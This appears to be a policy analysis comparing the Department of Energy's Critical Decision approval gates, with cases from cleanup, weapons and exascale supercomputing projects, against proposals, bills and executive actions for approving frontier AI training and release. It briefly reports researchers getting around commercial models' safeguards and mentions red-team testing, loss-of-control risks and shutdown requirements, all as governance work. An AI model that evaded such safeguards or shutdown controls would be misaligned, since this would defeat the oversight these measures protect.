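DOE sometimes stops large projects. Of the 35 large cleanup projects that GAO identified in July 2025, DOE had cancelled three and put six on hold. In 2012, it stopped work on a waste facility at Hanford because of technical and management problems, after investing about $3 billion.

NNSA cancelled a Savannah River plant meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel during construction, well after CD-3. In October 2018, one day after a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against halting construction, the agency told the contractor that it would end the contract, according to Defense Daily's *Department of Energy Starts Process to Turn Plutonium Disposal Plant*. Although DOE owned the project and controlled its budget, it had to win in court before it could stop. NNSA then decided to convert the building into the plutonium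 plant that could now cost $25 billion.

To replace the cancelled plant, DOE planned to dilute the surplus plutonium and dispose of it underground. GAO listed the construction project for this work as meeting its $997 million baseline in June 2025, although the project had only recently begun reporting. That month, the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) set out plans to halt the dilution program, apart from DOE's legal obligations to South Carolina, while officials considered whether industry could use the plutonium as fuel. The halt was planned because of a change in policy, not because of the project's cost or progress.

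Projects can also be halted for lack of money through no fault of their own. In May 2025 NNSA put a uranium recycling project at Y-12 on hold before it had reached CD-2, because overruns on other projects at the site had left a gap in its funding. Projects that have passed CD-3 are expensive to abandon, so a project still in design may lose funding to cover their overruns.

### What the figures can show

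It is hard to test whether the gates work, because there is no group of similar DOE projects without gates to compare against, and the gates themselves produce much of the data a test would need. NNSA does have some large projects outside the DOE order that requires the gates, such as an expansion of its Kansas City factory through lease-to-own agreements, estimated to cost $6.4 billion. GAO left such projects out of its assessment because they don't have to meet the same requirements for cost and schedule estimates, which makes them hard to assess reliably.

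The figures also don't show what caused an overrun. The project may have been unusually hard, the contractor may have been weak, or DOE may have set the baseline before the design was ready. Distinguishing these causes takes good records, which DOE doesn't always have. In March, GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, found that costs on the most expensive cleanup projects had risen by more than $2 billion since 2022. DOE couldn't fully explain the increase, partly because headquarters didn't always have access to key project documents. DOE has since begun adding missing peer reviews to its central database.

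The figures also leave out any bad projects that officials dropped because they expected a reviewer to reject them. So the overruns don't prove that the gates are useless, but they do show that a project can pass CD-2 and CD-3, with an independent cost estimate, and still cost 50% more than DOE promised. Cost estimators can learn from decades of finished buildings. Someone reviewing a frontier training run for safety would have much less evidence, and we can't use DOE's cost data to estimate how often that reviewer would be right.

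### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Despite the overruns, DOE has moved towards fewer outside approvals. In March 2025, Secretary of Energy Wright ordered the department to raise the limit for delegating projects to the national laboratories from $50 million to $300 million (Wright, 2025, *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution*). For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, DOE would require independent reviews only at specific Critical Decisions, as long as the work was going well. Larger projects would keep the full process.

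The laboratory directors had proposed the $300 million figure themselves. John Wagner, who chairs their council, told Zhang (2025), in *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories*, that the process makes sense for a complicated machine but adds less value for routine work such as an office building, and that $50 million no longer buys what it once did. Department of Energy officials promised savings of hundreds of millions of dollars in *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025). One laboratory director, quoted in the department's *ICYMI* (2025), said that an approval that would normally take six months had taken a few days. That example concerns a single request for proposals, and the director was one of the people gaining authority.

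The Office of Science soon gave laboratory directors the power to approve Critical Decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories. The directors work for the contractors, so a contractor could now approve the next stage of its own project. Officials told GAO that the directors had already been reviewing the same documents before sending them to headquarters, which made federal approval look redundant. NNSA's lawyers, however, advised that these decisions are inherently governmental and that the agency can't delegate them to people outside the government. NNSA therefore kept the approvals, though it got permission to limit many of its independent reviews to those the law requires.

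DOE's case for speed is fairly strong if the aim is to protect money. The 20 delegated projects will cost at most about $2.8 billion in total, less than the overrun on the two uranium buildings, so it makes sense to move scarce reviewers to the projects that can lose the most. But small projects aren't necessarily easy. Eight of the sixteen NNSA projects had original baselines below $300 million, and five of those overran by 30 percent or more.

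GAO mainly worried that problems would be discovered later. Officials expected the Secretary's memorandum to end the requirement for regular peer reviews on projects below $1 billion, because those reviews take place between Critical Decisions. Eight laboratory projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion were already under construction, with planned schedules of about 5 to 12 years, and each would have lost its annual review. GAO had credited these reviews for the Office of Science's success. GAO also noted that DOE had set no goals for the reform, and the Office of Science had no estimate of the savings.

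In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote that 53 percent of DOE's project portfolio, representing over $24 billion, was at risk of breaching its baselines or expected to do so, which they took as a reason for more oversight. A supporter of the reform could reply that those projects got into trouble under the old rules.

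The order the U.S. Department of Energy approved in August 2026 adopted much of the memorandum and in places went beyond it. Contractors can now receive authority over projects below $300 million at weapons plants and other sites as well as laboratories, and over more expensive projects if the risk is relatively low and the contractor has a sustained record of success. The contractor must give the program office a project plan, performance targets and milestones. It can't approve its own mission need, because nobody below the head of a program office can make that decision, known as CD-0.

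The order also kept one of the safeguards GAO wanted, the annual peer review for projects above $300 million. Projects between $100 million and $300 million no longer get that review, although they still need independent cost estimates. A week later, officials said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that a wider set of updated directives would give scientists more time for research while preserving strong oversight.

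According to GAO, the Office of Project Management lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, leaving fewer people to oversee projects. Fewer mandatory reviews will reduce its workload, but it still has to examine the largest and hardest projects.

DOE has promised to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar size and complexity by the end of September 2027. The comparison could be the best evidence yet on what the approvals add, but the two groups already differ. The Office of Science kept control of eight projects below the $300 million limit, for reasons that included poor performance, staff shortages, unsettled scope and nuclear hazards. If the delegated projects do better, it may be because they were less risky from the start.

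## What happened when DOE applied the gates to computing

DOE has applied the Critical Decisions to both supercomputers and software research. The Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, is the closest DOE has come to gating something like AI development. An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, about fifty times as many as the machines the project measured its progress against.

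The project paid about 1,000 people to write scientific programs and supporting software, and six companies to develop hardware. The programmers wrote for machines that didn't exist yet, using methods that might not work. AI developers planning their next model are in much the same position. But reviewers judged the project on cost, schedule and performance, not on whether its software could do harm.

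### Running research as a construction project

The exascale computing project was an odd candidate for the gates, because DOE's definitions exclude basic research and the project covered only research and development. The gates applied to it because DOE's chief financial officer decided to treat exascale computing as construction, according to the September minutes of DOE's scientific computing advisory committee (ASCAC 2017). DOE budgeted separately for preparing the sites and engineering the machines.

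The Deputy Secretary approved CD-0 on 28 July 2016 and wanted CD-1, along with early purchasing under CD-3A, by that November, according to the minutes of ASCAC (2016). In a preliminary review that September, reviewers endorsed the approach and the team but asked for more detail in the cost analysis. DOE later merged CD-2 and CD-3. Lori Diachin (2024), the project's last director, dated the baseline to 1 June 2019 in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* and reported that the project passed its CD-4 review on 17 April 2024.

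The baseline therefore came almost three years after CD-0, when the researchers were already well into their work. DOE had requested $205 million for the project for fiscal year 2019 alone, according to the minutes of ASCAC (2018), and two-thirds of that year had passed by June. Research has no single starting point comparable to breaking ground on a building after CD-3, so DOE used the gate that normally starts the work to set terms for work already in progress.

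The managers also adapted DOE's planning rules. Mike Heroux, who led the software side, described in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2024) how each software team started with a short paragraph for each year of the project. A few months before a year began, the team turned its paragraph into four to six activities with dates and shares of the budget. It added staffing and completion criteria a few weeks before each activity started. Small changes outside this cycle got a light review, and large ones got a formal review. The aim was for everyone to understand and agree to the changes, not to prevent them.

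The project used this freedom to make 366 formal changes after CD-2 and CD-3, more than one a week. The changes had a total value of $107 million, or 6 percent of the project's cost. Two three-month extensions accounted for $58 million of that. Researchers had got access to the exascale machines later than planned, which Diachin attributed to the pandemic. The project had enough time and money in reserve to absorb the extensions and still finish within its baseline.

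Diachin reported that the project came in on time and under budget, but the budget figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Heroux, a team whose costs matched its plan had usually just kept a stable staff and paid salaries. Teams also didn't always describe planned features in detail, so they could trim a feature and still count it as finished. Earned value works better for a tunnel, because it's easy to measure how much has been dug.

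### Four measures of success

The better evidence is in the project's four key performance parameters, the minimum results it had to achieve for CD-4. Its former director, Doug Kothe, listed the final results in *Exascale Computing Project History and Lessons Learned* (2025).

| What DOE measured | Minimum to pass | Result at CD-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of scientific work in 11 existing applications | 6 applications improve at least 50-fold | 10 applications |
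| New abilities in 14 other applications | 5 of 10 civilian and 2 of 4 nuclear weapons applications can run their test problem | 9 of 10 and 3 of 4 |
| Use of 76 software products by other programs and computing centres | 34 of 68 points | 63.5 points |
| Milestones for the six hardware companies | 214 of 267 | 267 |

Finalising the formula for each application in the first group took several years, according to Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting*. The 50-fold target was the ratio between the theoretical speeds of the new and old machines. The measure penalised teams that had started with good code, because an application that already ran efficiently in 2016 had less room to improve. Some applications were doing something entirely new and had no earlier speed to compare with, so the project added the second measure.

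Outside experts checked each application's result. The team wrote up its run, an expert reviewed the report, the team replied and the expert signed off. The report then went to the federal project director. The process took four to thirteen weeks. The project's managers also learned not to specify tests in too much detail, because researchers found better ways to run them as they worked. They concluded that they should have decided in advance how much room to leave for the experts' judgement.

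The project easily beat all four minimums. The researchers may have done excellent work, the minimums may have been low, or both. A low pass mark makes sense for research because some of it will fail, and the project would still have been useful if only half the applications had succeeded. A safety review couldn't work this way, because passing half the tests wouldn't make up for the dangers found in the other half.

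### What the process cost

In an October 2025 talk that he labelled solely his own opinion, Kothe guessed that unneeded process under DOE's order had used up about 10 percent of the project's money and time. He put a question mark after the figure. Ten percent of the whole project would be about $180 million and nine months.

He also said that the leaders were mostly absent for two to three months before each review, though he wondered whether that was such a bad thing. With one review a year, that would be a sixth to a quarter of their time. In the early years, many research teams found it painful to accept the project's money because of the reports and meetings that came with it. Diachin agreed that the burden was heavy at first, while the managers worked out how to adapt rules written for buildings to software.

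On the other hand, being a formal project saved the Exascale Computing Project some money. DOE's research programs normally contribute part of their budgets to small-business research and to projects that the laboratories choose themselves, but the project was exempt. Kothe valued the exemption at another 10 percent. By his rough figures, it could have paid for the extra process, although DOE as a whole gained nothing, since the contributions would have funded other research.

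Kothe said people treated the 2016 mission need as "Commandments" set in stone. Yet the needs he listed were broad and did not rule out AI. They included making exascale machines useful for important applications, building software that would last, and keeping the United States ahead in high-performance computing. The rigidity seems to have come less from the stated need than from the detailed scope that DOE built on it, and from people's reluctance to reopen either.

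AI became far more important while the project was running, but Kothe estimated that less than 5 percent of the project's investment went into it. That would be under $90 million. The project's leaders needed six months to persuade their DOE sponsors to start any formal work on AI, and they began by giving eight laboratories $500,000 each. Near the end, the project approved a $1.8 million extension for machine learning, and four teams used Frontier, the first exascale machine, for this work until March 2024.

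Kothe now sees this as a missed opportunity, and he asked whether the project should have sought a later completion date and a larger budget to do more. He didn't want to make room for AI by dropping work the project had already promised. A fixed baseline makes it hard to add a new field, because the project has to drop promised work, use up its reserve, or ask for a new baseline. A manager who asks for a new baseline risks appearing to have lost control of the project.

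DOE set the baseline about a year before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, so the argument that the project should have moved sooner is easier to make in hindsight. A project that pursued every promising field might have finished nothing. When the leaders proposed simulating quantum computers, the sponsors told them to "stay in our lane", and Kothe thought this was probably good advice. He also credited the formal scope and change process with keeping the project focused while the technology around it changed.

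He also praised the stable funding, which he called a game-changer, and the performance measures, which gave separate teams a reason to work together. DOE's sponsors supervised lightly and let the leaders move money and change the scope. Congress and the White House budget office also liked having a project with measurable results. Much of this would not carry over to a private AI company. The paperwork was worth tolerating because the gates helped the project win steady public money, and a company that already has the money would do the paperwork without that benefit.

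### Aurora's changing baseline

The supercomputers went through the gates as projects of their own. Aurora, at Argonne, was part of a project called ALCF-3, which also covered the machine's power and cooling, according to the Department of Energy's *Projects*. DOE first planned a 180-petaflop (0.18-exaflop) machine with an Intel processor that Intel later dropped. The processor was not a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

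In 2017 DOE's computing office received extra money on condition that it deliver an exascale machine by 2021. It chose to make Aurora that machine, with more than five times the planned speed and a new design that uses Intel GPUs. ALCF-3 therefore needed a new baseline, and in November 2017 a review panel recommended approving it, according to the December minutes of ASCAC (2017). When a committee member asked about the change, the official in charge said the machine would use new technology that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing.

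The process could cope with a complete change of hardware. DOE kept the project and reviewed a new plan, but setting a new baseline couldn't speed up chip delivery. By the time ALCF-3 had passed CD-3, DOE expected delivery in 2022 and CD-4 in March 2024. Installation finished in June 2023, and the Exascale Computing Project's researchers got full access that November. In May 2024 Aurora reached 1.01 exaflops with 87 percent of the machine running. Argonne opened it to researchers worldwide in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025), more than three years after the 2021 target.

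The gates probably weren't the main cause of the delay. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, went through the same process and had its CD-1 review in the same month as Aurora's new baseline. It became the world's fastest supercomputer in May 2022. Frontier used AMD chips, and the difference in suppliers seems a more likely explanation than the shared process.

Aurora's delay did surprisingly little damage to the Exascale Computing Project. The project's measures specified what an application had to achieve on an exascale machine, but not which machine or chip it had to use. Its teams wrote software that could run on GPUs from several companies, and all 16 of the Office of Science applications that met their targets by early 2024 did so on Frontier. If the baseline had required results on Aurora, the project could easily have failed to meet it. This is good evidence that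 a baseline should fix the result and leave the hardware open, although it helped that DOE was buying more than one machine.

DOE planned Aurora's successor in a similar way. *ALCF-4 Project Overview* (Ramprakash, 2024), presented at an August 2024 review, set out minimum requirements that didn't specify a chip. They included an average of three times Aurora's performance across a set of applications and a power limit of 40 megawatts. The project's technical director, Kevin Harms, listed the alternatives, including new parts for Aurora, time on a commercial cloud and an entirely new machine. The chosen option had to be working by 2030. The project also aimed to explore how DOE could deploy new technology faster, but only for later machines.

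### Discovery and Lux

In October 2025 DOE announced two more machines for Oak Ridge, both with AMD chips (*Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers*, 2025). Discovery, which DOE is buying through its "traditional procurement model", should arrive in 2028 and be much faster than Frontier. Lux is a co-investment with AMD, and DOE promised to deploy it in early 2026. Officials said the new partnership model would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months.

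Lux took longer than DOE had promised. AMD later said it expected funded research projects to start on the machine in October 2026. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, reported that it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on 16 November. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the machine was live. That was about thirteen months after the announcement, which is still fast compared with Discovery. DOE will have waited more than two years for that machine even if it arrives at the start of 2028.

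DOE did not say in its announcement whether Lux was exempt from the Critical Decisions. It put the public and private investment in the two machines at more than $1 billion but gave no figure for Lux alone, so DOE's share of Lux may have been too small for the gates to apply. Even if they did apply, the laboratory might have been able to approve Lux itself under the new $300 million limit for delegated projects. The two machines were bought in different ways, but it is unclear whether the gates applied to only one of them.

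Lux was also delivered faster for simpler reasons. AMD was already selling Lux's chips in 2025, while Discovery will use a later generation that was not yet available, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems*. Lux is also much smaller. Its Top500 score of 221 petaflops is less than a fifth of Frontier's, which Discovery is supposed to exceed by a wide margin. A supplier can deliver a modest number of existing chips quickly under almost any approval process.

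DOE gave up some of the machine's time in return for AMD's investment. Half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, DOE's program for using AI in science, and the other half is for paying customers. AMD will use some of that second half for its own development and testing. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will pay for this time at a rate that covers Oak Ridge's costs. DOE can still control who uses the machine because Oak Ridge operates it on DOE's behalf.

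Lux is tiny compared with the clusters that companies use to train frontier models. Oak Ridge rates it at 20 exaflops for AI training, which uses less precise arithmetic than the Top500 test. That is about what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do at the same precision, or less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Its thirteen-month timeline is therefore a poor guide to how long DOE or anyone else would need to approve and build a cluster for a frontier training run.

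## Existing proposals and rules for approving AI models before training or release

DOE decides when to buy its own supercomputers, but no US law requires a private company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. Several writers have proposed such a requirement. The federal government has begun to influence when companies release finished models, and members of Congress have written bills that would let it block a release.

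None of these plans is modeled on the Critical Decision process. The proposals for approving training borrow from nuclear safety, rocket launches, drug approval and financial regulation. Any comparison with DOE's gates therefore has to draw on separate literatures on managing public construction projects and regulating AI developers.

### Plans for approving training runs

Belfield (2024) proposes the most gradual plan, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A company would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models became more capable, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting). The assessment would cover the model's expected abilities, the protection of its weights and the plans for testing it. Outside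 assessors could comment. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run would go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

Belfield adds stricter security rules and audits of large data centres, which would help the government detect secret runs. At a separate release gate after training, the regulator would review independent tests of the finished model and could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training before release. Companies that refused to take part could lose the right to build up large stocks of advanced chips, which would give the regulator some of the leverage DOE gets from its budget.

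Starting with notification lets a government learn from the notices before it decides whether it needs a veto. Belfield also argues that risk assessments would add little work, because only a few companies do frontier runs, they do them once or twice a year, and they already plan them carefully. That may be true of the paperwork, but waiting for an answer could cost a company far more. The plan's starting point in the United States was a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

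The blog post *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes raising the maximum size of a training run only if a model trained under the previous limit passes a regulator's tests. Developers register their plans with the regulator, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit, and developers train models up to the new size. The regulator treats all models it receives by 30 June as if they had arrived together, then tests them. It might keep some tests secret, and could give competitors limited access to try to expose unsafe behaviour. Models that pass can go on sale from 31 December, and safety researchers study them over the following year.

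The registered plan works a little like DOE's performance baseline, because the regulator compares the result with what the developer said would happen. A model has to behave as predicted as well as pass the tests. The fixed dates also reduce the pressure to race, since a developer that finishes in February gains nothing over one that finishes in June. But while DOE approves each project separately, this scheme raises the limit for everyone once some models have passed. As the post describes it, a company whose own model failed could still train a bigger one the next year.

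The scheme assumes that tests developed on one generation of models will still work on the next, and that much of AI's progress comes from larger runs. The post acknowledges that the scheme doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training, and that developers can improve a model after its main run or build a dangerous one with far less compute. One reader objected that a company might find a method that needs 10 to 100 times less compute, then use the resulting model internally without submitting it.

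The same reader expected the regulator to stop approving anything as models approached superintelligence, because every model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The post answers that models two or three generations behind the limit need no approval, so a refusal delays a model but can't ban it forever. This works only while the limit keeps rising. If every model at the current size fails, the limit doesn't move and no more sizes become exempt from approval.

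In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for training above a compute threshold. An applicant would submit a plan for managing the risks of development and use, including how to shut the system down. Operators of large data centres and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need separate licences. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI wants an independent regulator, but accepts that Congress might put the regulator inside an existing department and gives DOE as an example.

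ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI. DOE's reviewers mostly assess whether a project is ready, and a team whose project isn't ready can fix the problems and return. A regulator enforcing ControlAI's bans would have to refuse some projects however well the developer had prepared. Because the regulator couldn't tell from an application exactly what abilities a training run would produce, it would have to enforce much of the bans during or after training. If read strictly, the ban on AI that improves other AI would also stop developers from using their models to write code and run experiments for the next model.

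Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a regulator could begin work before there is a finished model to test.

### The executive order of June 2026

The main federal policy in force is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order deals with models with advanced hacking abilities. It requires officials to develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".

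The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The general public may have to wait longer. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

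Officials might see a model before its training ends, since a developer can approach them during development, but the order gives nobody the power to delay a training run. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The clause doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, so it doesn't rule out every restriction on a model.

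The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that attackers could target federal systems holding sensitive details about models. The order provides no new funding.

### Why critics call the result licensing

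Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls took both models offline for everyone, although the Brennan Center (2026) described them as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they followed a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

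On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their cybersecurity models.

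Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the government was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it first and when the company could release it. It argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, and that Congress had never explicitly authorised it. The president's opponents on the left are not the only critics. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that its author was right to warn that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval.

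The White House responds that participation is voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. The critics seem right about the pressure, since a developer that has just watched a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. Still, OpenAI's public launch was delayed by only about twelve days, and two cases in one month don't establish how the government will treat every later model.

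The arrangement also lacks much of what makes a licence fair to the applicant. A DOE project director can look up in the order which documents each gate requires and who will decide, but an AI developer's rights under the framework are much less clear. The Center for American Progress worried that officials could secretly give only one political party early access to a model before an election. It accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wanted Congress to make any such power temporary and to require public disclosure and court review.

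The legal basis for anything stronger is weak. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have used the order to create mandatory permits without an existing or new statute. Even a statute would face constitutional objections. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the open release of models would be a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before publication.

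The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders couldn't tell, among other things, which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

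The administration has added a second voluntary arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which concentrates on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's task force on advanced AI has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor can tell a company that its controls are poor, but hiring one doesn't let the government decide whether the next training run goes ahead.

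### A testing program inside DOE

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a DOE program to test the most powerful AI models for risks such as loss of human control and use as a weapon. Expert teams would try to break the models' safeguards, and each developer would get a formal report of the results. Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) introduced the bill in September 2025.

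Developers would have to take part and give DOE what it asked for, which could include the code, training data and weights. The bill prohibits only deployment, even though its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which looks like a first step toward requiring approval for training runs. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could train a model and let its own staff use it for months without breaking the prohibition.

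The bill doesn't create a full release gate either. A developer must take part in the program and supply the information before deploying a model, but the model doesn't have to pass anything. Even if DOE reported that the model was dangerous, a developer that had cooperated could still release it. At a Critical Decision, by contrast, an official has to approve the next stage.

DOE would gain information. The duty to supply it is separate from the ban on deployment, so a developer that refused could face fines even if it never released the model. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, which would total $90 million over a 90-day run, or about a fifth of the $430 million cost of the run calculated earlier. However, the duty may not apply from the start of a run. The bill covers systems "trained" with more than a set amount of compute, and a developer could argue that a model doesn't qualify until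 its run has passed that amount.

The sponsors meant the program partly as preparation for a stronger law. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing hardware. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. DOE would therefore use its staff's technical knowledge to collect evidence about whether to have gates, but it would not use its procedure for approving projects. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

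### The bills of late 2026

Newer bills go further, but they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department instead of DOE. Hashim and colleagues compared three of them on 4 December. All three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and two Republicans backed in July, required audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

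The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling development. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies' own staff use them and before release. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the inputs to development.

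Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably use this power to cap the size of the next run. The cap would resemble the rising limit in the rolling-threshold scheme, but without a fixed schedule. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

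Other drafts deal with stopping a model rather than approving it in advance. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Anthropic's draft proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

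The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### State and foreign rules

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A regulator can learn a good deal from these documents, but developers don't have to wait for a regulator's approval.

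The European Union's AI Act also relies on duties, which the European Commission alone enforces for frontier models. One is to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act's definition of a serious incident concerns harm from AI systems in use, so an incident at a developer that causes no physical damage might not count. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents.

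Britain has no dedicated AI law, although Belfield pointed to proposed bills there in 2024. Its government institute tests frontier models, but this doesn't give it a veto over their training or release.

The main plans and rules differ mostly in where they put the decision.

| Plan or rule | Status in December 2026 | What the government would do | Type of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's path | Proposal | Receive notices and risk assessments, later approve runs and releases | Run and release |
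| Rolling thresholds | Proposal | Cap run size each year, test models, approve sales | Run and release |
| ControlAI's licences | Proposal | License training, data centres and applications | Run, with further control over use |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Test models that developers volunteer | None on paper; release in practice, according to critics |
| S. 2938 | In committee | Test models and collect information | Partial release gate with no pass mark |
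| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approve models before release | Release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill | Block dangerous models | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Test models before internal use and release, limit growth | Internal use and release, with possible limits on runs |
| State laws and EU AI Act | In force | Enforce duties such as incident reporting | None |

### Whether review should come earlier

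Most of the federal bills focus on release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting at that stage. It recommends giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and making decisions to block or release a model time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Review at release comes too late to address the risks of theft and internal use, and Belfield gives theft as one reason for scrutinising models earlier. Before the run, a reviewer could check how the company will protect the weights, when it will test checkpoints and what results would make it stop training. The reviewer could do this well because none of these checks depends on an accurate forecast of the model's abilities.

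Deciding from forecasts whether a planned model would be too dangerous to train is much harder. Later tests may reveal that a regulator was wrong to allow a run, but nobody may ever find out that it was wrong to refuse one, since the model won't exist. The regulator will therefore find it difficult to learn whether it is refusing too many runs.

The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June provide evidence both for and against an approval gate before training. Officials reacted within about a day to models that were already in use, and earlier contact might have given everyone more time. But the reported problem was a way around the safeguards of a finished product, which reviewers who had approved only the training plan would probably have missed. An early gate can't replace tests before release, and those tests will miss some problems too.

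Delay is the other common objection. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. Slow approval of training runs could do the same. The harm to a company would depend on how it used its chips while it waited. It could use them for experiments, but a competitor might still release its model first.

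An early gate would also increase the risk of political abuse. If officials block a finished model, a court can at least look at how it performed in tests, but if they block a training run, the court has to rely on the same uncertain forecasts as the regulator. Publishing the criteria would help, but officials could still show some favouritism wherever the rules allow for expert judgement.

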